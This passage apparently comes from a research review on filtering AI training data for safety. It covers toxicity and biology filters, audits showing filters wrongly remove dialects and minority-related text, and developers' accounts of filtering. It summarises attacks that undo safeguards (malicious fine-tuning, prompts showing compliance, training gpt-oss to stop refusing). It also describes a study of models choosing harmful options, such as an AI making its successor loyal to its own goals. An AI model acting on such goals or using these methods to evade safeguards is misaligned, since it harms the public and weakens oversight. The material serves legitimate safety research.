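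None of the four models learned from unfiltered text, so this experiment supports adding instructive examples but doesn't show that filtering alone does harm. The best time to start depended on how people would use the model. Starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models under ordinary generation, while starting immediately worked best with the search program.

### Retesting the models with deliberate attacks

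O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know why filtering had worked so well for biology and so badly here. In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, they took two of Maini and colleagues' safety-trained models, one pretrained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful material. They attacked both and had a language model judge whether each answer to 250 harmful requests was correct and whether the attacked model had tried to help.

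The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers. It was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of a model complying. Circuit breaking, the safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, protected both models well.

This result agrees with Maini and colleagues' finding that filtering alone does little to prevent compliance. The experiment is also a more relevant test of misuse, because the fine-tuning was a deliberate attack. But the models had a quarter as many parameters as those in the biology experiment and, unlike those models, had been through safety training. The kind of text the filters removed may therefore not fully explain why the two results differ.

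### Removing and adding text about AI

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might learn that an AI assistant is supposed to behave that way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), including O'Brien, tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as a baseline. The study concerns harm a model might do of its own accord, not harm a user asks for, but it is the clearest test of whether filtering can change a propensity.

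The researchers used a word list to remove text about AI and negative text about other intelligent non-human characters. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining ones. They trained two other models on unfiltered data plus about 1% of artificial documents. In one set, AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved well, and in the other they behaved badly.

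To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 scenarios with the help of a language model. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Each scenario has one acceptable and one harmful option. The artificial documents covered situations from the scenarios based on articles, but not those from the scenarios based on textbooks. These are the shares of harmful choices before any safety training:

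| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering alone reduced harmful choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the result doesn't prove that negative stories about AI caused the harmful choices. Adding thousands of documents about bad behaviour for each article scenario had only a small effect on those scenarios and none on the others. Random choice would give 50%, so the 51% may reflect the lack of a clear preference more than learned misbehaviour.

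Adding good examples worked far better than filtering, even for situations the documents had not covered. Combining the two did about as well as adding good examples alone, so filtering may not help a developer who already adds good examples. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After safety training, the model that saw them only at the end made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw them throughout.

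The model trained on good examples kept its advantage after safety training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Most of the safety training dealt with toxic or dangerous requests, so training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have narrowed the gap. The model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the unfiltered one after safety training, which resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan.

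Filtering lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 48%. Adding good examples throughout training lowered it to 45%, with drops of 11 points each on an easy science test and a test of physical common sense. Adding them late lowered it to 47%. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so they don't know how much of these differences is due to chance. The scenarios measure only which option a model picks in a short test, and these models were too weak for more realistic tests.

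### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues tried to explain why filtering affects biology and toxicity differently. They suspect that filtering can build a durable safeguard against knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. They do not expect this for propensities that need no precise knowledge, such as toxicity, attempts to comply with harmful requests, or following a particular set of principles. They think a model may need to understand bad behaviour in these cases in order to avoid it.

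Another, simpler reason to expect this difference is the amount an attacker has to teach the model. A few examples in a prompt can show a model how to be rude or that it should comply with requests. They can also supply the answer to one technical question, as the open-book biology test showed, but they can't teach a whole field.

In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues similarly say that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text. The update reviews existing research, and Casper, who led *Deep Ignorance* with O'Brien, helped write it, so it is not independent support.

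O'Brien and colleagues formed their hypothesis partly to explain the results of Li and Maini, so those results can't be used to test it. Their own retest is a valid test, and its results matched their prediction. Longpre and colleagues' older results fit only part of the hypothesis. The strictest filter halved toxic output, which contradicts any claim that filtering has no effect on propensities. But the model still produced a good deal of toxic text when given toxic prompts, as expected if a propensity is easy to bring back.

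Tice and colleagues' results challenge the hypothesis most seriously, because filtering alone made models noticeably more likely to follow acceptable principles, one of the propensities on O'Brien and colleagues' list. The results do not contradict the hypothesis if it is only about durability, because the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models measured their default behaviour, not how quickly somebody could train the filtered one to behave badly.

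The part of the hypothesis about knowledge also has exceptions. Viral proteins are precise information and were rare in the protein data, yet restoring the filtered models' capability took little compute. Medical knowledge is precise but common on the web, and removing individual medical tokens made that knowledge far harder to restore than removing whole documents did. Rarity may therefore matter mainly because rare subjects are easier to filter out completely.

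Models also don't always need to understand harmful text to avoid it. Rathi and Radford's token-removal model learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Recognising an unfamiliar subject may be easier than recognising malice in everyday language, but these experiments don't test that explanation.

The claim that filtering does not make a propensity durable could be tested by fine-tuning Tice and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models on examples of harmful choices. It would be refuted if the filtered model took many times as much training to reach the same rate of bad behaviour. The claim that filtering durably keeps knowledge out of a model would be in doubt if a filter removed nearly all text on a rare technical subject and the model still relearned it as quickly as one that had undergone unlearning. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling attack, which speeds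 up relearning, comes close to this result. The fairest test would filter toxic text from one model's training data and dual-use biology from another's, keep the models otherwise identical, give them the same safety training, and compare how much fine-tuning each needed to match an unfiltered model.

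## Audits of what filters remove by mistake

The experiments described so far trained models to measure how much capability filtering removes. An audit takes less compute because the auditor examines the discarded data directly instead of training a model. The auditor runs a filter over a sample of raw web pages, or obtains the pages a developer has thrown out, and labels them by subject, by the people they mention or by the writer's dialect. People can label a few hundred pages by hand, but larger samples need software.

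The auditor can then calculate what share of the removed pages were harmless, which measures waste, and what share of each group's pages the filter removed, which measures unfairness. If a filter removes 100 of 1,000 pages about nursing and 300 of 10,000 about sport, it removes more pages about sport but a larger share of those about nursing (10% versus 3%).

### The word list behind C4

The creators of C4, the collection of web pages that Longpre and colleagues later filtered for toxicity, discarded every page containing any word on a public blocklist. The list was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the collection with and without this step and found that the list removed 30 million of 395 million pages. These made up 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because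 a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

The researchers sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% of pages may still have been harmful, since the list also contains slurs and a page about politics can be hateful. In a small check by hand, 22% of the discarded pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual.

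The differences between dialects were much larger. A program trained on tweets estimated which variety of American English each page was closest to. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English was already rare, and by these figures the list cut its share from about 0.11% of pages to 0.07%. The exact rates are uncertain because a program trained on tweets may partly rely on swear words to recognise dialects.

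### From missing text to a worse model

Testing whether missing text makes a model worse requires training on the filtered data, which an audit doesn't do. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues ran this test at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They removed pages from C4 that the toxicity scorer Perspective rated above a threshold, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The strictest filter kept 22% of the pages and raised the loss by 7% on the least toxic test pages and by 34% on the most toxic.

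Filtering raised the model's loss more on text about some groups than others. The model trained on unfiltered data had nearly the same loss on sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. The loss also rose more on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans, although the unfiltered model had a lower loss on the Hispanic American text. It rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. A smaller corpus might explain a general rise in loss, but it wouldn't easily explain these differences between groups.

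Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with safeguards added after pretraining. They made GPT-2 less toxic by fine-tuning it on clean comments, steering its output or choosing the least toxic of several answers. One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on tweets mentioning minorities. With another steering method, perplexity on African American English rose from about three times the figure for White-aligned English to almost 400 times that figure at the strongest setting.

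Xu and colleagues attribute these errors to the examples used to train toxicity classifiers. Labellers unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect or the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. A developer who leaves the pretraining data unfiltered will therefore still face the problem if they later use the same kind of classifier.

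### Audits of newer corpora

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to keeping out harmful text, often described too vaguely to reproduce. They then ran seven filters on web pages collected in August 2024, more than five years after the April 2019 snapshot used for C4, and used an encyclopaedic database to identify the gender and origin of people named in the pages.

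All five filters for harmful content removed a larger share of the mentions of Western women than of Western men. The word list used for C4 had the biggest effect, removing 4.2% of the women's mentions and 2.3% of the men's. Women made up only 20.6% of the mentions of Westerners before filtering, and the list would reduce that to 20.3%, so it adds far less imbalance than the web already has. The removals were also uneven across occupations. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often.

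The filters also flagged different text as harmful. Of the sentences that one toxicity classifier flagged, another flagged only 36%. The choice of classifier therefore affects which text developers lose.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences from pages in the same web crawl. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. One flagged sentence described how a doctor scrapes a wart to examine it, and a student objected that removing the sentence would deprive people with warts of useful health information. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on ordinary text is probably different.

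The study also reports that, among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These are not removal rates, because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged. They may show that sexual vocabulary, rather than slurs, was the usual reason for flagging sentences about transgender people.

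*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a safety classifier on Dolma 3, an open corpus from 2025, and checked 975 documents that the classifier had rated severely harmful. Only 2.7% were severely harmful, and 61% were benign. The mistakes included source code, records of website ownership and safety data sheets, which tell workers how to handle chemicals safely.

The researchers deliberately set a low threshold because they planned to add comments to the flagged documents instead of deleting them, and a needless comment does little damage. A developer who used the same classifier and threshold to delete documents would lose a lot of harmless text, some of it about safety.

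### Losses from quality filters

Filters that don't target harmful content can also remove text about minorities. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited DataComp, a collection of captioned web images. DataComp's developers used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its picture and kept the highest-scoring 30%. The filter was less likely to keep captions containing words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" than captions with other identity words. In a sample of pictures showing one face, software counted 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards.

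The filter kept 48% of the English captions, a higher rate than for any other language, as expected, since CLIP had learned from English captions. The filter may also have removed more pictures of some groups because those pictures appear on websites with poor captions.

Hong and colleagues estimate that DataComp's full collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs still contained at least six million sexually explicit captions, although an earlier filter was supposed to have removed sexual material. A filter can therefore remove many harmless pictures and still miss much of what developers wanted it to remove.

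For text, quality filters may sometimes do more damage than toxicity filters. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of slang used by LGBTQ people, a quality filter's scores were related to how well a one-billion-parameter model predicted each term, but a toxicity filter's scores were not. This is a reason not to blame safety filtering for every gap in a model's knowledge, although it doesn't prove that the quality filter caused the poor predictions.

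Quality filters can also favour particular subjects. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the self-descriptions on 10.3 million websites to study whose pages these filters remove. One widely used set of rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from sites about law. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

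Quality filters also don't reliably remove harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested one that selected text for its resemblance to Wikipedia. It kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

### Languages other than English

There is much less evidence about other languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that filters can misjudge local idioms, dialects and slurs that a group has reclaimed. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), language identification programs work badly on less common languages, so filtering can discard almost all text in them. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) searched German, French, Swiss German and Italian data for offensive words, but it searched only text that stayed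 in the corpus, so it doesn't show what harmless text was removed. Stranisci and colleagues leave audits of other languages to future work.

*Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss language model whose developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. They removed the same share from every language, but the right share depends on how much toxic text a language has. Even if the classifiers ranked documents perfectly, four fifths of the removed documents would be harmless in a language where 1% of documents were toxic, and half of the toxic documents would remain in a language where 10% were toxic.

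### How an average hides a lost subject

A developer could make all these mistakes and see no change on a general benchmark. Suppose a test has 50 subjects with 200 questions each, and a filter removes most text about sexual health. The developer replaces that text with ordinary web pages, which slightly improve scores on the other subjects.

| Subject | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
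| Sexual health (200 questions) | 70% | 30% |
| The other 49 subjects (9,800 questions) | 70% | 70.8% |
| All questions | 70.0% | 70.0% |

If the questions have four options, the filtered model scores close to chance on sexual health. It answers 80 fewer of those questions correctly but about 78 more elsewhere, so its total falls by only about two. Scoring each subject separately would reveal the loss, but only because the test includes sexual health. Similarly, the filtered image generators kept nearly the same quality score even though they could no longer draw a playground.

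Measuring loss instead of counting correct answers can still miss a filter's bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least *ε*, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens rises by at most −ln(*ε*)/*n*. Suppose the filter accepts all texts except those about actresses, of which it accepts one in 100. The model then produces such texts about 100 times less often, but the loss per token on a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046, because the increase is averaged over all the tokens. The proof covers only filters on a model's output, but Welbl and colleagues warn that similar concerns apply to filters on training data. Although a large gap in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, a small gap doesn't show that a filter is fair.

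### People who need the removed text

Word lists often remove the frank text about sex, drugs and disease that clinicians need. Biosecurity researchers need the dual-use biology that a filter removes on purpose. Content moderators need models that recognise abuse, but in Welbl and colleagues' experiment, a toxicity detector built on the most strictly filtered model had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model.

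The remedy depends on whether the filter was right to remove the material. A developer should return harmless medical pages, such as those about warts, to the corpus because they need no access restrictions. Reweighting the remaining data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, can help only if enough similar material is left.

Text that is both useful and dangerous could go into a separate database for trusted users, an idea from O'Brien and colleagues. This could work well for looking up facts, since their filtered models did well on open-book questions. It would probably help less with work that draws on a whole field. For that work, a developer could give approved laboratories a version of the model fine-tuned on the removed data, or switch on a module like those of Roland and colleagues. A filtered protein model was cheap to restore, which is bad for security but would make such versions cheap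 to produce.

Somebody would still have to decide who counts as trusted, and an independent researcher might find it harder to qualify than a large company. The arrangement also can't help people who speak a dialect whose text the filter removed, because they need the ordinary public model to understand them.

### Filters as a tool of censorship

The filters in these audits removed text about minorities by accident, but a government or company could do so deliberately. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that methods for making models safe work equally well for political control. A word list can remove text about a particular historical event from the training data, and a classifier can remove text expressing a whole viewpoint. Better language models make such classifiers easier to build. A model that has never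 read about an event can't describe it unless later training or the prompt supplies the information.

Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of sensitive keywords. They add that censorship can spread to models whose developers never intended it. Some Western models avoid sensitive subjects when users write in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the text available for training.

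Ball and Hackemann concede that only well-resourced actors with access to the whole training process can filter the data and retrain a model. Changing a model's hidden instructions or blocking its answers takes far fewer resources. They also acknowledge that a government can simply ban the models it dislikes.

The concession rules out small groups, but Ball and Hackemann worry most about states and large AI companies, which have the resources. A better objection is that censors already had word lists, so safety research adds less to their power than the title implies. The research may add more by making filters precise enough to remove an idea without noticeably harming the rest of the model.

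Weak tamper resistance would be an advantage if a censored model had open weights, because outsiders could fine-tune it on the missing history, much as researchers restored viral knowledge to protein models. People who can use a model only through a company's service cannot do this, and may not know that anything is missing.

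## Released language models and their developers' accounts

The companies behind the most widely used language models keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot audit it as they can a public web corpus. Outsiders depend on what each company publishes in a model card (a document describing a model's training and tests), a technical report or a launch announcement. These accounts show that several companies filter for safety, but they seldom contain enough detail to work out what the filters achieved.

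### Who filters what

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released in August 2025, to remove harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. For Gemma 3, an open-weight family from the same year, Google removed child sexual abuse material, some personal information, and pages that failed its quality and safety policies. Google did not mention weapons or hacking when it described these filters.

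In its 2023 report on Llama 2, an open-weight model, Meta explained that it had deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data. It wanted the model to be useful for detecting hate speech, worried that heavy filtering would erase some groups of people from the data, and expected safety training to need fewer examples if the toxic text stayed in. For Llama 3, the open-weight successor released a year later, Meta instead blocked websites that it ranked as harmful, sites known for adult content, and sites likely to contain a lot of personal information. It did not support either choice by comparing filtered and unfiltered models.

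It is less clear whether Anthropic filtered knowledge about weapons from the training data of any released version of Claude. Chen and colleagues described how the company filtered out such knowledge for an experiment on a medium-sized model. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic mentioned only general cleaning, such as removing duplicates and classifying documents.

| Model | What the developer removed | Share of data removed | Published comparison with an unfiltered version |
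|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Harmful and adult sites, personal information | Undisclosed | None |
| gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially on biosecurity | Undisclosed | None |
| Gemma 3 | Abuse imagery, personal information, content against policy | Undisclosed | None |
| Claude | Weapons knowledge, in an experiment | Undisclosed | For the experimental model only |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security-related data, in later training | Undisclosed | For hacking but not for coding |

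The *International AI Safety Report* found that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarised a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and nine of those had results by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately.

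GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, August 2026) surveys the protections that leading developers use and identifies five: pretraining data filtering, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Once a model's weights are public, only filtering and the evaluations that informed the release still offer much protection, so the missing details matter most for open-weight models.

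### gpt-oss and the worst-case test

The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters and the smaller one about 21 billion. OpenAI said in the model card that it had reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed-weight model. OpenAI did not publish the filters' error rates.

The company did publish an unusually demanding test of the finished model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. They trained it to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The tasks were relevant biology problems, which the model worked on with a web browser, and hacking exercises for cybersecurity.

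Even after this training, the model did worse in both fields than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model. It stayed below the level that OpenAI's policy calls "High" capability, at which the company requires stronger safeguards. In biology it was slightly ahead of some other open-weight models then available, but not enough to advance the frontier substantially. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the weights.

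The attack was more realistic than O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning on scientific papers, because the model could also search for what the filter had removed. An outsider would have struggled to match OpenAI's staff and computing power. The test therefore gave OpenAI good evidence for its decision, at least when judged against the other models of August 2025.

After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss stayed below the "High" level in biology, but this is weak evidence that the filter worked. The fine-tuned model also stayed below "High" in hacking, for which OpenAI described no filter, so a model can fall short without any filtering. The biology result might likewise reflect the limits of gpt-oss's size and training. To isolate the filter's effect, OpenAI would have had to apply the same fine-tuning to an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. If both models had ended up with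 the same biology score, even a low one, the filter would have added no protection against this attack.

Google's evidence on Gemma 3 also doesn't show how much filtering contributed. The company tested the models with multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and judged their knowledge to be low. That result is reassuring about the models, but a small model may know little about these hazards whether or not its developer filtered the data.

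### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly three trillion parameters, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. According to Baptista's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot also published a comparison with a similar version trained without removing this data. No other developer of a large open-weight model in the table had published such a comparison.

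Moonshot AI removed the data late in the model's training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of its predecessor, Kimi K3. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) specifies that Moonshot removed the data from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and from reinforcement learning. Filtering at these stages would not remove what K3 had already learned about security in pretraining. Rathi and Radford's test of a late-starting filter suggests that such a delay makes filtering less effective.

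Moonshot tested the models on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for Moonshot's earlier model and an open-weight rival on the same test. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test had 21 tasks |
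|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

If each score is the share of tasks solved, the four scores fit a test of 21 tasks or a multiple of 21, and no other size below 200. With 21 tasks, the filter's whole measured effect would be two tasks, and two training runs on identical data could easily differ by that much. A larger test would make the difference more convincing, but Moonshot's conclusion that filtering reduced the model's offensive ability is still based on a single pair of models.

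The effect, if real, is small. Without the removal, the additional training raised the score by 57 points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by about a sixth. An attacker could also make more attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the scores would imply a success rate per attempt of about 54% without the removal and 43% with it, and two more attempts would more than offset the removal. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would probably help less than this.

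Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that push the limits of what AI can do in hacking. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed-weight models that have been public for at least three months. The released version also scored just below DeepSeek's open-weight model, whereas the version without the filter scored just above it. But a limit based on competitors' releases rises whenever they release a better model. Even with the filter, K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of these tasks as Moonshot's previous open-weight model.

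The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the safeguards on the earlier model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. K3 was still well behind the best American models. In an attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest models averaged 28.5. If K3.1 Pro's refusals are equally weak, its protection against misuse comes mostly from the data filter.

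The released model is strong at coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, it scored 65.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. However, the filter could have lowered these scores while the larger amount of reinforcement learning raised them by more. Moonshot has both versions, so it could measure the filter's effect by running the coding tests on each.

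The comparison also doesn't measure tamper resistance, because Moonshot didn't attack the models before testing them. If the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' $50 fine-tuning run rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the same run on K3.1 Pro would cost about $20,000. The compute could cost less, because K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. Running such a large model takes many processors and a lot of skill, and using reinforcement learning to teach it to hack might take longer than training it on papers. But a criminal group or a government could afford to spend many times $20,000.

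### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

Moonshot found that the model became better at exploiting flaws as post-training increased, although the company had not set out to teach it this skill. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the skill to security material scattered through the general mid-training data and to security tasks among the many used for reinforcement learning. Deleting both can still leave most of the skill in place, because much of it is ordinary programming.

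Suppose a program accepts a name from a user without checking its length, so a very long name overwrites other data in memory. To fix this, a programmer has to notice the missing check, understand how the program stores data, and work out what happens when the input is too long. An attacker starts with the same steps. Textbooks, bug reports, and software update notes explain such mistakes so that other programmers can avoid them. A filter that removed all these explanations would leave a model that writes insecure code and can't repair it.

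Virology also overlaps with harmless biology, but it is easier to filter than material on software flaws. O'Brien and colleagues' word list could pick out relevant documents because papers on dangerous pathogens use many terms that are rare elsewhere. Much of the knowledge consists of laboratory findings that a model trained on general biology can't easily infer. By contrast, anyone who can read a program's code has the information needed to find its flaws.

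Moonshot's test gave the model the program's source code and a short hint, and the flaws were so recent that the model probably had not read much about them in training. The test was in effect an open-book exam, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one on that kind of exam. A test of stored facts about known attacks might have shown a larger effect from the same filter.

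A model can also correct its own code by running it, reading the error message and trying again, sometimes hundreds of times, whereas checking a biology answer may take weeks in a laboratory. This quick feedback is also why developers can use reinforcement learning so heavily for code. Filtering text does not remove skills that the model acquires through practice, and general debugging tasks may teach much of the skill needed for hacking even after the developer deletes the tasks labelled as security.

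This is compatible with the results of Roland and colleagues, who separated cybersecurity from the rest of a model about as well as they separated virology. They measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, and a model can be bad at that and still find a mistake in a program.

O'Brien was more hopeful in 2025. He thought it plausible that offensive hacking would be hard to filter out without harming other software skills, but added that he had once thought the same about biology. Moonshot's result doesn't settle the question, because the company filtered late. A proper test would require excluding security material from the start of pretraining, then comparing the model's hacking and ordinary programming skills with those of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

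A filter that removed a model's ability to find software flaws would also hinder defenders, who use the same ability as attackers. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that rarely receive a security review.

### A negative report from a laboratory

Earlier in 2026, a researcher who had worked on misuse at a frontier laboratory said that the laboratory had tried filtering out weapons knowledge, but that this did not provide enough assurance against misuse. The researcher expected filtering to become less effective as models came to rely less on what they had learned and more on tools for doing their own research. The researcher favored safeguards that a developer can adapt to new threats and update against new jailbreaks. Filtering might still be worthwhile, the researcher thought, for subjects with few legitimate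 uses or for papers describing how people monitor and control AI systems.

This testimony is useful because the leading laboratories can train larger models than academic researchers can and rarely publish failures. O'Brien welcomed it but replied that people should see more evidence before changing their minds in either direction. He asked how much dangerous capability the laboratory's filter had removed compared with an unfiltered baseline, and how much related knowledge it had also removed. He also asked whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages, and whether the laboratory had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

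O'Brien's team had found that replacing the removed documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A laboratory that only deleted the documents might have got a worse result from an equally accurate filter. O'Brien also asked whether the laboratory had used textbook-style questions or tasks that experts had designed for agents. The answer could explain why his team and the laboratory disagreed, since a filter that works well when a model must rely on remembered facts might work poorly when the model can look things up.

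His questions do not refute the report, because a laboratory could have run every comparison he asked for and still reached the same conclusion. He also agreed that crude filtering would struggle to remove a subject precisely. But without the details, nobody can tell whether the disappointing result came from filtering in general or from one poor filter.

O'Brien also disputed how much the loss of dual-use knowledge matters, suggesting that perhaps only a small number of scientists need it, while the risk comes from the general public. More than 99% of users could then manage with the filtered model, and registered biologists could use a copy retrained on the removed material. This would work only for a closed-weight model, since a single leaked or published copy of the retrained version would make the removed knowledge available to the public.

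### Working out what the filter removed

Some critics argue that filtering will offer less protection as models improve, even if the filter makes no mistakes. People worked out how to make every existing weapon from more basic knowledge, so a model that reasons well enough could in principle do the same. The only sure way to prevent this would be to remove the basic science or the ability to reason, which would ruin the model for other uses.

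In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested, in simple cases, whether a model could piece together a fact that appears in none of its training documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and an unknown one, identified only by a code. The models could then report that the unknown city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models trained on the results of individual coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could state the formula connecting them.

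The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complicated hidden patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that deleting only the explicit statements of a fact will be less likely to stop better models from learning it.

However, the city experiment is easier than recovering a filtered subject, because the models had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect it with a code. A good biology filter is meant to remove the knowledge that a model would need to make such a connection. The coin and formula experiments required the models to work out something new, but the patterns were far simpler than a laboratory method.

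The experiments on model size also count against the argument so far. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, whereas it should shrink if larger models could easily infer what a filter had removed. But the largest model in these three studies had 5 billion parameters, several hundred times fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the researchers mostly measured prediction and short answers. A model that can reason at length before answering might recover much more. It is also no longer safe to assume that language models are poor at original work, a point defenders of filtering could make in 2025.

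The ability to infer what was filtered out may also matter less in biology than in programming. A model that derives an attack on a program can test it in seconds, but a possible biological method derived from general science can only be checked with an experiment, which somebody with no training may not be able to carry out.

### Looking it up

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024), before agents that search the web were common, that a model doesn't need to infer a missing fact if it can find it. They considered exact unlearning, which leaves a model as if it had never seen the removed data and is therefore equivalent to a perfect filter. Even such a model can use the removed knowledge if the prompt supplies it. For example, a model that has never read about tigers can still answer questions about them if the prompt explains that a tiger is a large striped cat.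 *UnUnlearning* concludes that developers will need to check a model's inputs and outputs, however thoroughly they remove knowledge from the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warned in 2025 that prompts and fine-tuning can supply what a filter removed.

The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* later confirmed the point for short passages. Critics of filtering further argue that to stop a filtered model from searching for dangerous material and reasoning about it, a developer has to train the model not to do so or monitor its use. They say the filter is unnecessary if those safeguards work and won't help if they fail.

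Filtering can still help, because other safeguards sometimes fail. Suppose monitoring misses one dangerous request in 100. An unfiltered model would answer that request from memory, while a filtered one would first have to find the material, which gives monitoring more chances to detect the attempt. The material may also be behind a paywall, in a restricted database or spread over dozens of papers. Filtering would then slow attackers down but not stop a persistent one.

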